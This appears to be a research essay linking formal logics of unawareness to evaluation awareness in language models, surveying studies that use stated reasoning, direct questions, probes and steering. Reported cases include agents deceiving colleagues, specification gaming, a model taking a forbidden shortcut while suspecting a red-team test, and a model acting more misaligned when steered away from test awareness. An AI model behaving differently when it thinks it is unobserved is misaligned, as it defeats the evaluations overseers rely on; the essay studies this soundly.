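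The invoice agent's weights don't pose a problem here either. Even if they make it impossible for the agent to entertain t, the agent can't establish by reasoning alone that it has those weights. Elliott considers one more attempt to find a claim that an agent can know in advance to be beyond its awareness. A man uses "Silly" to name the claim with the shortest English expression among all those he is unaware of, and thinks, "I am not aware of Silly". If the name picks out a claim, he knows by reasoning alone that his thought is true. But reasoning doesn't tell him which claim Silly is, so there is no particular claim that he knows to be beyond his awareness.

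The epistemic view gives a far more useful notion of unawareness for the tested agent, since a log field that the agent has not interpreted no longer makes it aware of tests. But the conjunction argument is unaffected. Reasoning alone shows that "p and not p" and "t and not t" are both false, so they still count as one claim on this view.

### Why plausibility fails for knowledge

Someone who accepts coarse contents and AU introspection has a reason to reject the second half of plausibility, at least for knowledge. Under that half, an agent that is unaware of a claim does not know that it does not know the claim. Let N be the claim that the agent does not know that it is unaware of t.

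If the agent knew that it was unaware of t, it would be aware of what it knew, and so, by AU introspection, aware of t. It would then know something false, which is impossible. So N, the claim that the agent does not know it is unaware of t, is true in every state. We reached N by reasoning alone, so on either coarse view it is the same proposition as any tautology. The invoice agent knows the tautology that the invoice is valid if it is valid, so it also knows N. But the 1998 proof showed that AU introspection and plausibility together imply that an agent unaware of t cannot know N.

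Holliday also gave up plausibility at this point. Elliott explains why plausibility should go and AU introspection should stay, even though both seem to rest on the thought that a claim about t can't be entertained without t. AU introspection fails if there is a claim of which the agent is necessarily unaware, whereas plausibility fails if there is a claim that the agent can entertain in some circumstances but can never know. AU introspection gives an example of the second kind of claim, that the agent is unaware of t, but plausibility gives no example of the first kind.

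Other counterexamples do not involve introspection. Nobody can know that there are no beliefs, since knowing it would involve believing it. "The agent does not know that there are no beliefs" is therefore true in every state. If the content of a belief is just a set of possibilities, an agent that knows even one tautology knows this too, even if it has no concept of belief.

Rejecting AU introspection on metaphysical grounds wouldn't let us keep plausibility, because the same examples count against both. If the coded note is about what the agent does not know, rather than what it is unaware of, the agent can know that the note is true and so know that it does not know t. For belief, the argument fails at its first step, since an agent may falsely believe that it is unaware of t. This is how the infinite model of belief could satisfy both plausibility and AU introspection.

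An agent with no idea of a test has turned out to know something about its own unawareness of tests. This looks like an argument against the coarse view to anyone who thinks the content of a belief is finer-grained than a set of possibilities. Elliott expects this objection and regards it as the essential point of Dekel and colleagues' argument.

### Is this only the old problem?

Elliott agrees that the result is odd but calls the theorem "an old problem dressed up in new clothes", and he says the same of the conjunction argument. According to *The Problem of Metaphysical Omniscience*, Lewis's view implies that there is only one necessarily true proposition, and that everyone knows it vacuously. So a child who knows that it is either raining or not knows every truth of arithmetic. Philosophers who have considered and accepted this consequence will not change their minds on hearing that the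 invoice agent knows N.

This seems correct about N, which is a problem only for someone who already thinks that "the session is a test or it is not" differs from "the invoice is valid or it is not". But people accept coarse contents for different reasons, and unawareness is a bigger problem for some of those reasons than for others. A common defence is that sets of worlds model an ideal reasoner. On this view, the child doesn't know the theorem but would know it after enough perfect reasoning, so the model is wrong about the child only because it idealises, like a model of a road that ignores friction. This defence doesn't cover the invoice agent, because a perfect reasoner without the idea of a test would still be unable to think that the session is a test or it is not. Unawareness therefore adds a problem for those who accept coarse contents as an idealisation, but not for those who, like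 Elliott, accept them as an account of what beliefs are, because they can say that the agent believes the tautology under a description it understands.

Finer contents leave part of the older problem unsolved. The events p and "p or t" are already different sets, yet an agent that believes the first and reasons perfectly should believe the second unless something prevents it, as the awareness list does in Elliott's model. A theory with finer contents also needs some limit on the contents available to a given agent. So both approaches need to represent awareness, but they differ over what it applies to.

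### Adding a question to the set of worlds

Several philosophers have tried to find a kind of content that is finer-grained than a set of worlds but coarser-grained than a sentence. Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, makes beliefs depend on questions, which he represents as partitions of the space of worlds. A belief state assigns an answer to each question the agent is sensitive to and assigns nothing to the rest. The agent believes a claim if the claim is a partial answer to some question and the agent's answer to that question implies it.

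Suppose the invoice agent is sensitive only to the question whether the invoice is valid. That question has the same two cells as in Fritz and Lederman's model, so the agent again believes p but not "p or t". But the whole space is the union of both cells, so the agent believes everything that is true in every world, including "the session is a test or it is not". Elliott compares the two models and concludes that Yalcin's partitions have essentially the same function as his own awareness lists. The content of a belief is still a set of worlds, so the theorem and the conjunction argument apply as before.

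The question can also be part of the belief itself. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal describe this approach as treating belief as a relation between an agent, a question and an answer. This separates the two tautologies, because the invoice agent can accept the tautology as an answer to "is the invoice valid?" without accepting anything as an answer to "is this a test?". But they argue that question-sensitive belief avoids some problems of logical omniscience only to face closely related ones.

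### Adding a topic

The case for finer contents is strongest when it explains why some consequences of a belief come with it and others don't. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, use Robert Stalnaker's example of William III, who may have known that England could avoid war with France but did not know that it could avoid *nuclear* war with France, because he had no concept of a nuclear weapon. Yet one can't know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late. Hawke and colleagues explain this by saying that the claim that Jones is late is part of the claim that he is horrendously late. Saying that people infer one from the other wouldn't explain it, since anyone may fail to draw an inference.

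On their account, the content of a claim consists of its topic and the set of worlds where it is true. A claim and its negation have the same topic, and the topic of a conjunction or disjunction combines the topics of the claims it joins. One claim's content is part of another's if the second claim implies the first and the second's topic includes the first's. An agent in a given frame of mind knows a claim if the claim is true in every world that frame leaves open and the frame's topic includes the claim's topic.

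Suppose the invoice agent's frame of mind leaves open w1 and w2, and the frame's topic is the validity of the invoice. The agent knows p and "p or not p". It does not know "p or t" or "t or not t", which are true at w1 and w2 but are partly or wholly about tests. Say also that an agent is aware of a claim if the frame's topic includes the claim's topic. An agent aware of a conjunction is then aware of both parts, as the conjunction argument assumed. But the rest of the argument fails, because "p and not p" and "t and not t" have different topics, even though neither is true in any world.

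The account can also satisfy the 1998 conditions for knowledge. Hawke and colleagues' definitions don't specify the topic of a claim about knowledge or awareness, but we can add the rule that the topic of any claim about the agent's knowledge or awareness of t includes the topic of t. If the agent is unaware of t, it is then also unaware of being unaware of t, and it can't know that it doesn't know t. The agent knows "p or not p" without knowing N, because N is partly about tests.

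The table shows which pairs of claims have the same content on each view. The last column is for a theory on which the objects of belief are sentences.

| Claims | Metaphysical | Epistemic | Worlds and topic | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this is a test" and "this has the feature that the field marks" | same | different | different | different |
| "p or not p" and "t or not t" | same | same | different | different |
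| p and "p and (p or t)" | same | same | different | different |
| "p and t" and "t and p" | same | same | same | different |

The last row matters because sentences distinguish beliefs implausibly finely. An agent that believes that the invoice is valid and the session is a test hardly needs a second belief that the session is a test and the invoice is valid. Topics let us draw the distinctions we need to model unawareness without separating beliefs that differ only in the order of their parts. Economists had arrived at nearly the same structure for their own reasons. In Li's product model, an event is a set of states together with the questions it is about.

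Coarse contents also leave out how a belief is built from simpler thoughts. In Fritz and Lederman's partition models, an agent can explicitly believe that the invoice is valid and the supplier is new without explicitly believing that the invoice is valid. Its partition need only separate the states where both are true from all the others. Fritz and Lederman could say that this agent has a single concept, perhaps "permitted first payment", which applies in exactly those states. Such an agent is possible, but the model gives its belief the same content as the belief of an agent that has put two thoughts together, and only the second agent must also have the thought that the invoice is valid. The coarse theorist can add that thought to the second agent's list of beliefs, but can't derive it from the content of its belief.

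Adding topics creates another problem. If a frame of mind covers a topic, then by the definition above the agent knows in that frame every truth about the topic that holds in all worlds, however hard it is to prove. Hawke and colleagues use separate frames of mind to explain why someone may know two things without putting them together. In their example, Jones knows which cities Mary and Fred live in, and that Fred's city is further north, but does not realise that Mary must go north to see him. Separate frames don't explain how someone could fail to know a hard theorem that belongs to a single frame. The account therefore handles missing ideas better than missing proofs. This is a weakness in a general theory of knowledge, but a minor one in a theory of unawareness, which is supposed to describe agents that reason well with the ideas they have.

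Whether topics are the right addition is still open. *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics* (Jago 2024) investigates an alternative that represents a claim's subject matter through whatever would make the claim true. Work on the question-based approach also continues, for instance in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević 2025).

### What behaviour could decide the matter

Elliott thinks the real threat to coarse contents comes from action. If agents do what they expect to satisfy their desires, then the beliefs we attribute to them affect what we should expect them to do. On the coarse view, a mathematician who spends years on the Riemann hypothesis already knows the one necessary truth, so the coarse theorist has to say she is trying to find out whether a particular *sentence* expresses it. If no plausible assignment of coarse beliefs and desires made sense of what people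 do, we would have to abandon either the coarse view or this theory of action.

He doubts that unawareness will supply such a case. To refute the coarse view with N, we would need an agent that behaves as if it did not believe N. But it is hard to say how believing N would show in behaviour. Agents act on what they think they can change, and an agent that believes a necessary truth thinks that truth will hold whatever the agent does. For example, someone who dislikes being unaware of things has no reason to try to change a state of affairs she regards as inevitable.

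We can try to construct a test for the invoice agent. One instruction is to pay an invoice if it is valid. Another is to pay an invoice if it is valid and, in addition, either it is valid or the session is a test. The two instructions require the same payments in every possible case. Suppose the agent follows the first and stalls on the second. The defender of topics says this is because the second instruction concerns something the agent can't think about, while the coarse theorist says the agent doesn't know which rule the second sentence expresses. We can't avoid relying on the wording by teaching the agent the rules from examples, because no example could distinguish them.

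This difficulty affects any two claims that reasoning alone shows to be equivalent. They never call for different actions, so an agent can treat them differently only because of how they are presented, and a coarse theorist can always attribute the difference to uncertainty about the presentation. An exact rule linking beliefs about a question to choices might help. Hoek proposed one in 2022, as part of an account on which a belief state is a web of questions and answers. But in *Idle Questions* (2024), Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal object that the link is too rigid, and that the account has much the same problems of omniscience it was meant to solve.

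Elliott treats the issue as an open empirical question, and takes the success of ordinary decision theory, which mostly uses coarse contents, as a limited reason to keep them. A failure on one sentence won't settle the question, but a pattern of failures would be better evidence. If the invoice agent failed on one awkward sentence about tests but handled a paraphrase, uncertainty about wording would be the natural explanation. If it failed on every sentence about tests, in every wording and every language it could otherwise read, and then began to handle them all at once, the coarse theorist would have to posit a separate uncertainty about each sentence and explain why they all disappeared together. It would be simpler to say that the agent had lacked a topic and had now acquired it.

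## Do trained models lack the idea of a test, or only fail to think of it?

A large language model is unlikely to fail on every sentence about tests. Its training text includes exam papers, software tests and articles about evaluating AI systems, and it can discuss all of these in many wordings. So if the invoice agent runs on such a model, it can entertain t, the claim that the session is a test. But it may finish the session without t ever coming up. It is then unaware of the test only in a weaker sense, because it isn't attending to t or never takes t into account when deciding what to do. A small network trained only to approve or hold payments, however, may not have learned to represent tests at all.

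### When "unaware" means not thinking of something

Two conditions that seemed safe for the ability to entertain a claim become doubtful for attention. One is closure under conjunction, since an agent may attend to each of two claims without ever attending to both together. Suppose the invoice agent, writing out its reasoning, notes early on that the supplier's address does not exist and much later wonders whether an evaluator wrote its instructions. It may never consider that both are true, although this is the thought most likely to change what it does. Fritz and Lederman's partitions avoid the problem at any single moment, but an agent takes up many questions over a long session, and the claims it has considered by the end need not correspond to a single partition.

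The other condition is that belief requires awareness. Elliott's case for it relies on reading awareness as the ability to entertain a claim. The condition may fail if awareness means attention, as the example of the number of stars showed. Suppose the invoice agent opened a folder named "eval" an hour ago, did not comment on it, and would answer "a test" at once if asked what kind of session this was. If readily available stored information counts as belief, the agent believes t without attending to it. If belief requires more, the agent may form the belief only when it hears the question. Its quick answer would not show which of these is true.

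### What four methods can detect

Researchers look for evaluation awareness in a model's stated reasoning, in its answers to direct questions, and in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They read the activations with a probe or alter them by steering. The table shows what researchers should expect to find with each method in the three agents we want to tell apart.

| Method | Unsure about t | Believes t is false | Has not thought of t |
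|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | a stated doubt, or silence | a statement that the work is live, or silence | silence |
| Direct question | a hesitant or unstable answer | "live work" | an answer formed after the question |
| Probe | a score between "live" and "test" | a score near "live" | no predictable score |
| Steering away from t | behaviour may change | little change | little change |

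### Stated reasoning

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, simulated a company where four employees' personal AI agents divide up a project for them on Slack, with a fifth agent acting for their manager. Two of the agents learn from private messages that their employees refuse to work with a colleague, and other agents then press them for reasons they are not supposed to reveal. The experimenters ran the simulation ten times with each of seven open-weight models. Counting each of the five agents in each run as a "seat" gave 350 seats. A language model judge labelled 132 seats as aware of being in an evaluation and 8 as ambiguous.

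Those labels overstate how many agents suspected a test. Only 1,417 of the 3,768 sentences that a second judge listed from the 140 flagged seats treated the agent's world as constructed. Many of the rest correctly described how a deployed agent works, such as waking up when a message arrives. After discarding these, Taraz and colleagues counted 90 seats in which the agent suspected an evaluation and 38 in which it noticed only a simulated environment, mostly because the clock moved forward whenever it used a tool. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90, and Kimi K3 suspected an evaluation in one of its 50 seats.

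The agents in the 38 seats noticed that their clock was artificial, but wrote nothing to suggest that they asked whether someone was testing them. They ran on language models, which can consider the idea of a test, so they look like agents that failed to think of t, though they may have thought of it without writing it down.

The models' behaviour would not tell us whether they lack the idea of a test or only fail to think of it. Two agents in each run had a secret to keep. Of these, 34 of the 41 that suspected an evaluation deceived their colleagues (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness of one (74%). Most of this gap is due to differences between models. The two DeepSeek models supplied 31 of the 41 suspicious agents, and they deceived at similar rates whether or not they suspected an evaluation. Taraz and colleagues found no sign that suspicion changed whether an agent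 deceived, but with so few cases they can rule out only a large effect.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found a much lower rate of stated awareness, which they describe as extremely low. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user does not want, such as inventing a summary of a missing article. But they call this rate a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without saying so and most developers release little of their models' reasoning text.

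In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office tasks that each had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. They tried to avoid obvious signs of a test. An automated search flagged 103 of 1,680 transcripts, and review confirmed 11 of these, or 0.65% of all transcripts, as clear cases of stated awareness. In one blocked task, a Gemini model reasoned that it would fail an alignment test if it broke the policy. In another run, a Gemini model identified a possible red-teaming exercise, a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour, but still used the shortcut to complete the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say they do not know how much unexpressed awareness their search missed.

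We can't compare 0.65% with the 26% of seats in the Slack study as measures of how often agents think of tests. The tasks and models were different, and Taraz and colleagues could read the full reasoning of their open-weight models, while the other search had only answers and whatever reasoning summaries were unencrypted. Training also changes how often a model mentions tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with the model), in which stated awareness rises from 20% to 80% over training. The model could presumably entertain the idea of a test throughout, so the increase must be in how often it thought of tests or mentioned them.

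When an agent mentions tests, its wording can show whether it is in doubt or holds a definite belief. If it doesn't mention them, any of the three cases is possible, and it may also have correctly recognised the test without saying so.

### Direct questions

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models the transcripts of 413 evaluation sessions and 333 sessions of real use, and asked them which kind each was. For each model, they chose up to five questions from a set of twenty, using the combination with which it did best on a small sample. A transcript's score is the share of the model's answers that indicated an evaluation. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, with ties counting as half. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5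 for guessing, and the newest release did best in each of the three commercial model families. Li and colleagues report that Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), found AUROCs of up to 0.83 on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and up to 0.95 for sessions in which the model acted as an agent.

These results confirm that the models can entertain t and apply it to evidence, but they don't show whether a model would have thought of t unprompted. Li and colleagues deliberately measure only the ability to tell tests from real use, not the tendency to consider the question. Asking a model whether it is being tested brings t to its attention, so an agent that had given no thought to tests is now either unsure or has an opinion. Developers can protect the original session by copying it and asking the copy, but the answer still shows only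 what the agent thinks once asked.

Three of the twenty questions do not mention evaluation. One asks whether the exchange seems to have arisen naturally rather than by plan. Such questions suggest the idea of a test less, but a model can answer that an exchange looks planned without thinking of a test.

The scores also don't cleanly separate doubt from false belief, because every answer must be one of two labels. A score of 0.6 means three out of five questions produced the "evaluation" label. The model might be unsure, or it might be confident each time but answer differently depending on the wording. Asking it for a probability would be better, as long as it answered honestly.

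Models that seem to recognise tests may also be partly recognising a writing style. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues had six models judge how much real-use conversations resembled evaluations. One of the six had written the assistant's replies in each conversation. All six judges rated the conversations with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least like an evaluation, and the identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores.

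### Probes

Researchers can use a probe to look for t in a model's activations without asking the model about it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used sixteen pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair, they took the difference between the two prompts' activations, then averaged these differences to get a direction from "evaluator" to "real user". A new prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction.

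In all six open-weight models examined, this score separated prompts written by real users from prompts in an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But when each model answered 1,000 of the benchmark prompts three times, a judge found no stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of its answers. Across individual prompts, the rank correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it never exceeded the highest correlation obtained with a random direction.

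The probe shows only that the models' activations carry information that separates the two sets of prompts. It doesn't show that the models know about the test and keep quiet. Benchmark prompts also differ from users' messages in style and subject, and a model's activations may reflect those differences without the model having any thought about tests. Similarly, the invoice agent's activations could differ between w1, where the session is a test, and w2, where it is not, even if the agent is unaware of t.

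A single scale also has no separate place for an agent that has not thought of t. Such an agent might score near "real user", like one that believes its work is live, or in the middle, like one in doubt. A probe trained to tell stated doubt, stated denial and silence apart would have the same problem as stated reasoning, because its examples of silence would include agents that had thought of a test and not said so.

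Probes offer some evidence about where models get the idea of a test. Heidari and colleagues studied Olmo 3 models at several stages of training and found that the base versions, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, already separated the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, strengthened the separation. In the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with any sign of stated awareness rose from 0.9% in the base version to 6.1% in the final one. This is what we would expect if the models learned about tests from ordinary text and later training made them more likely to apply the idea.

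*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a readable signal of evaluation awareness in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) builds on that work and reports that the ability to detect evaluations grows with model size according to a power law. In the formal models, an agent is either aware of a claim or not, so a gradual increase looks more like growing skill at recognising tests than like gaining an idea that smaller models lacked.

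### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is writing. Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models towards "evaluator", which raised the average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore has some causal connection with talk of tests. But steering, like a direct question, may introduce a thought of being tested that the model did not have before.

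Steering away from t can reveal more, because if the agent's behaviour changes, something connected with tests was probably already influencing it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against stated awareness of being tested. The model became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Unless the steering did some other damage, this suggests that the possibility of a test had been restraining the model in those scenarios, so the model was not simply unaware of that possibility.

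We still can't tell what state steering leaves an agent in. With a direction like Heidari and colleagues', steering away from "evaluator" means steering towards "real user". That may well produce an agent that falsely believes its work is live, but the comparison we wanted was with an agent that has no thought of the matter. Researchers can also ablate the direction, removing the part of the activations that lies along it. This doesn't push the agent towards either end, but it could just as easily leave the agent in doubt as leave it with no thought of a test. Anyone who uses steering to make a model "unaware", and so predict how it will behave in real use, needs to know which of these states they have produced.

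### Behaviour that depends on a test without any thought of it

All four methods are attempts to find out whether a model recognises a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, uses "evaluation awareness" for something that requires no recognition. Let R be the kind of session, either a test or live work, and let Z be some information available to the agent. The agent is evaluation-aware in this sense if its behaviour depends on a Z for which

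I(Z; R) > 0

Here I(Z; R) is the mutual information between Z and R, the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about R. It is zero exactly when Z and R are independent.

Suppose a small neural network handles invoices and receives only the sum, the supplier and the due date. It pays at once unless the sum is a round number. Suppose also that half of all sessions are tests, and that 80% of the developers' prepared invoices have round sums, compared with 20% of real ones. The mutual information between having a round sum and being in a test is then about 0.19 nats, and the network pays at once in 20% of tests and 80% of live sessions. It is therefore evaluation-aware by this definition, although it may have no representation of tests.

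Santos-Grueiro also gives an upper limit on such a difference in behaviour. The kind of session can affect the agent's action only through what the agent observes, so the action can't carry more information about R than Z does. If tests and live work are equally common, the probability of any action therefore differs between them by at most √(2 I(Z; R)). For the payment network this limit is about 0.62, and the actual difference is 0.6. If none of the network's inputs carried information about R, the limit would be zero, and the network would have to behave the same way in tests and live work.

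Santos-Grueiro illustrates the definition with simple policies for crossing a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in tests, but only half the time in deployment. One policy takes the safe path when it detects enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. It failed in 0.008% of simulated test episodes and 48.4% of deployment episodes, whereas a policy that always avoids lava failed in 0.009% and 0.024%. Nobody would say that a rule with a single threshold believes it is being tested, yet such a rule can satisfy the definition. But Santos-Grueiro wrote these policies by hand, so they don't show how often training produces one.

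A language model can satisfy it in much the same way. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to output a "refuse" label after a fixed preamble announcing an evaluation and a "comply" label after another announcing deployment. On new prompts, it chose correctly every time with the exact preambles, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases with paraphrases. It mostly responded to the paraphrases with no valid label, and the valid labels it did produce were nearly always "refuse", whichever kind of session the paraphrase described. If the model had been acting on the thought that it was in an evaluation, paraphrases should have worked about as well as the original wording. It seems instead to have learned to react to particular words, so its idea of a test, if it had one, had little effect on its output.

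The definition suits Santos-Grueiro's purpose of showing that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to deployment, since the reason for the difference doesn't matter there. But it tells us little about what an agent has in mind. An agent that recognises every test and acts exactly as it does in live work is not evaluation-aware by this definition, because its behaviour does not depend on what it has noticed. An agent may also count as evaluation-aware just for doing its job. If prepared invoices are faulty more often than real ones, validity is correlated with being in a test, and an agent that pays only valid invoices will behave differently in the two kinds of session. The formal definition does not seem to exclude such cases, even though it holds the history of the interaction fixed, because Santos-Grueiro's own examples of Z include properties of the inputs.

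Whether the payment network is unaware of t in the strict sense depends on whether it has beliefs. If it has none, it is unaware of tests only in the trivial way that a thermostat is. But if it also learns to tell valid invoices from faulty ones, and we count this as believing that a given invoice is valid, then it is closer than any language model to the agent in the formal models, which believes p and cannot entertain t.

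Even so, on the coarse-grained view, which treats contents as sets of states, whether the network is unaware of t depends on which states we include. The network can distinguish round sums from others. If the sum were round in every test state and in no live one, "the sum is round" and t would be the same set of states, and the network would count as aware of t. To avoid this, an analyst who takes this view has to include at least one state in which a live invoice has a round sum or a test invoice doesn't, even if no such session ever takes place.

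## Do a trained model's beliefs meet the conditions these models assume?

Most of the formal models assume an agent that treats equivalent claims alike, believes tautologies and draws the consequences of its beliefs. Theorists can stipulate that the invoice agent meets these conditions. If the agent runs on a language model, we have to decide what would count as one of its beliefs and then find out whether those beliefs meet the conditions.

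### Grounds for attributing a belief

Some sceptics hold that a language model can't believe anything, because all it does is predict the next word of a text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the goal of a system's training doesn't tell us how the system achieves it. Keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. They don't claim that any model does this, but they propose four requirements that an internal representation of truth should meet, each to some degree, before we call it belief-like:

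- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and probability, gives the same verdict on rephrased claims, and extends to logical combinations of claims.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce text, so altering it changes the output in the expected way.

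Coherence alone is not enough to show that a representation is the model's own belief. For example, a model could coherently represent what most people in the West believe without holding those beliefs itself.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they think its behaviour offers too little evidence of its beliefs. We can't pay a model for honest forecasts, and even if we could, it might not care about money. Interpretationists, by contrast, attribute to a system the beliefs and desires that make sense of its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable interpretationist theories imply that agents built on language models have beliefs. It adds that some versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs too, which is a reason to require further background conditions.

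In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether language models can be credited with degrees of belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case depended on one unknown fact. In sixteen prompts, they asked the model either how likely the fact was or what to do about it. If the model has a degree of belief in the fact, a single number per case should predict all sixteen responses. For the most capable models, it predicted them well. Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. Both ways, they ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Weaker models were much less predictable.

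All sixteen prompts concerned the same fact, so the experiment shows only that capable models have something like a stable degree of belief in a single claim. The formal conditions mostly concern how an agent's attitudes to different claims relate to each other. The experiment also did not examine the models' activations. A condition may hold for a model's behaviour but fail for its statements or for what a probe finds inside it.

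### Equivalent claims

If contents are sets of states, an agent has the same attitude to any two claims that are true in the same states. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this for stated answers by asking three models about future events, such as whether a film would score 95% or more on a review site. They used ten scenarios to test each of three rules: a model should give the same probability to two descriptions of one event, give an event at least the probability of anything that implies it, and give exhaustive alternatives probabilities that add up to 1.

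When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions in a scenario were asked in one chat, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4, and fell markedly for the older Qwen 2.5.

The separate chats may not reveal incoherent beliefs, because the formal conditions apply to one agent in one state, whereas two chats involve two copies of a model that have read different things. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing coherence only within a fixed role, such as that of a weather forecaster, for a similar reason. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case several times, then asked each resulting copy for a probability. They found that the earlier reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers, so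 a belief may belong partly to the model's weights and partly to the session. The good results within one chat are also open to doubt, because the model can see its earlier answers and may adjust the next one to fit them without having had a settled belief beforehand.

Small models give incoherent probabilities even when the experimenter supplies most of the context. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) simulated networks of agents that repeatedly state the probability of a claim after seeing their own last answer and their neighbours' answers. They then replaced the claim with its opposite and each probability p with 1 − p. An agent's two answers should add up to 1, but for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the sum averaged 1.18 over 2,304 cases. Two other small models also failed when the alternatives were as simple as a red and a blue token. The discrepancy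 was two to ten times as large as the change from a paraphrase, so these models were reacting to more than the choice of words. An agent that always answered 0.5 would pass this test, which illustrates why Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy as well as coherence.

More capable models are generally more consistent when the same question is put in different ways. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested small and mostly older models, and in all but one the correlation between answers to paraphrased questions averaged below 0.2. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision as a probability threshold for acting, as a pair of penalties for the two possible mistakes, and as a bet. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

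Trained models still make some incoherent probability judgements. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability. For the invoice agent, this law requires "the invoice is valid" to have the same probability as "the invoice is valid and this is a test, or it is valid and this is live work". If the agent assigns probability 0.3 to being in a test, and the probability that the invoice is valid is 2/3 in a test and 5/7 in live work, then it must assign probability 0.7 to the invoice being valid overall. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the seven models, and longer reasoning was not associated with less persistent incoherence.

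### Negation and conjunction

Nearly all models of unawareness assume that awareness is closed under negation and conjunction, and experiments with truth probes test a related property of language models. A truth probe is a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using the activations they produce. Researchers can test the probe on negated statements to see whether the language model represents truth in the same way for a claim and its negation.

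In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of one kind of probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements to a set of common facts. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the drop came from the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. In the 8B model, probes trained on simple statements also worked for conjunctions and disjunctions. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, the score for guessing, as a success.

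A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of a Llama 3.1 model. In layers 4 to 10, the probes had an AUROC near zero on negated statements, so they almost always ranked true ones below false ones. Perhaps these layers represent only whether a city and a country go together, so the probes score "Paris is not in Australia" as false. From the middle layers on, the probes handled negation correctly, but they still failed on statements about how many cities in a list of five are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but in a different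 form, so uniformity fails.

Awareness could still be closed under negation even if a probe that works for "this session is a test" fails for "this session is not a test". The model may still be able to discuss the second claim at length, which would show that it can entertain that claim. If awareness means attention, a probe that succeeds on the second claim doesn't establish closure either, because the experimenter has put the negated sentence in front of the model.

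*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third category, "neither", to the probe's usual two. This category need not indicate unawareness, because the experiment used synthetic statements to stand in for facts the model doesn't know, and a model can understand such a statement while lacking information about it. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) lets a model verify a claim, refute it, do both or do neither. It attributes "neither" to wording that fails to call up what the model knows, so the same verdict could come from doubt or from a thought that never arose. Some models often gave the contradictory verdict "both", with Llama models doing so on 52.9% of items from a set of factual questions.

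### Tautologies and consequences

There is little evidence on necessitation, or belief in tautologies. *From Scalars to Tensors* (2026) reports a test in which three models each assessed three tautologies ("2+2=4", "All bachelors are unmarried" and "It is raining or it is not raining") three times, giving 27 answers. The models expressed about a twenty-fifth as much indeterminacy for these as for uncertain claims, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave any of the three a truth value of 1.

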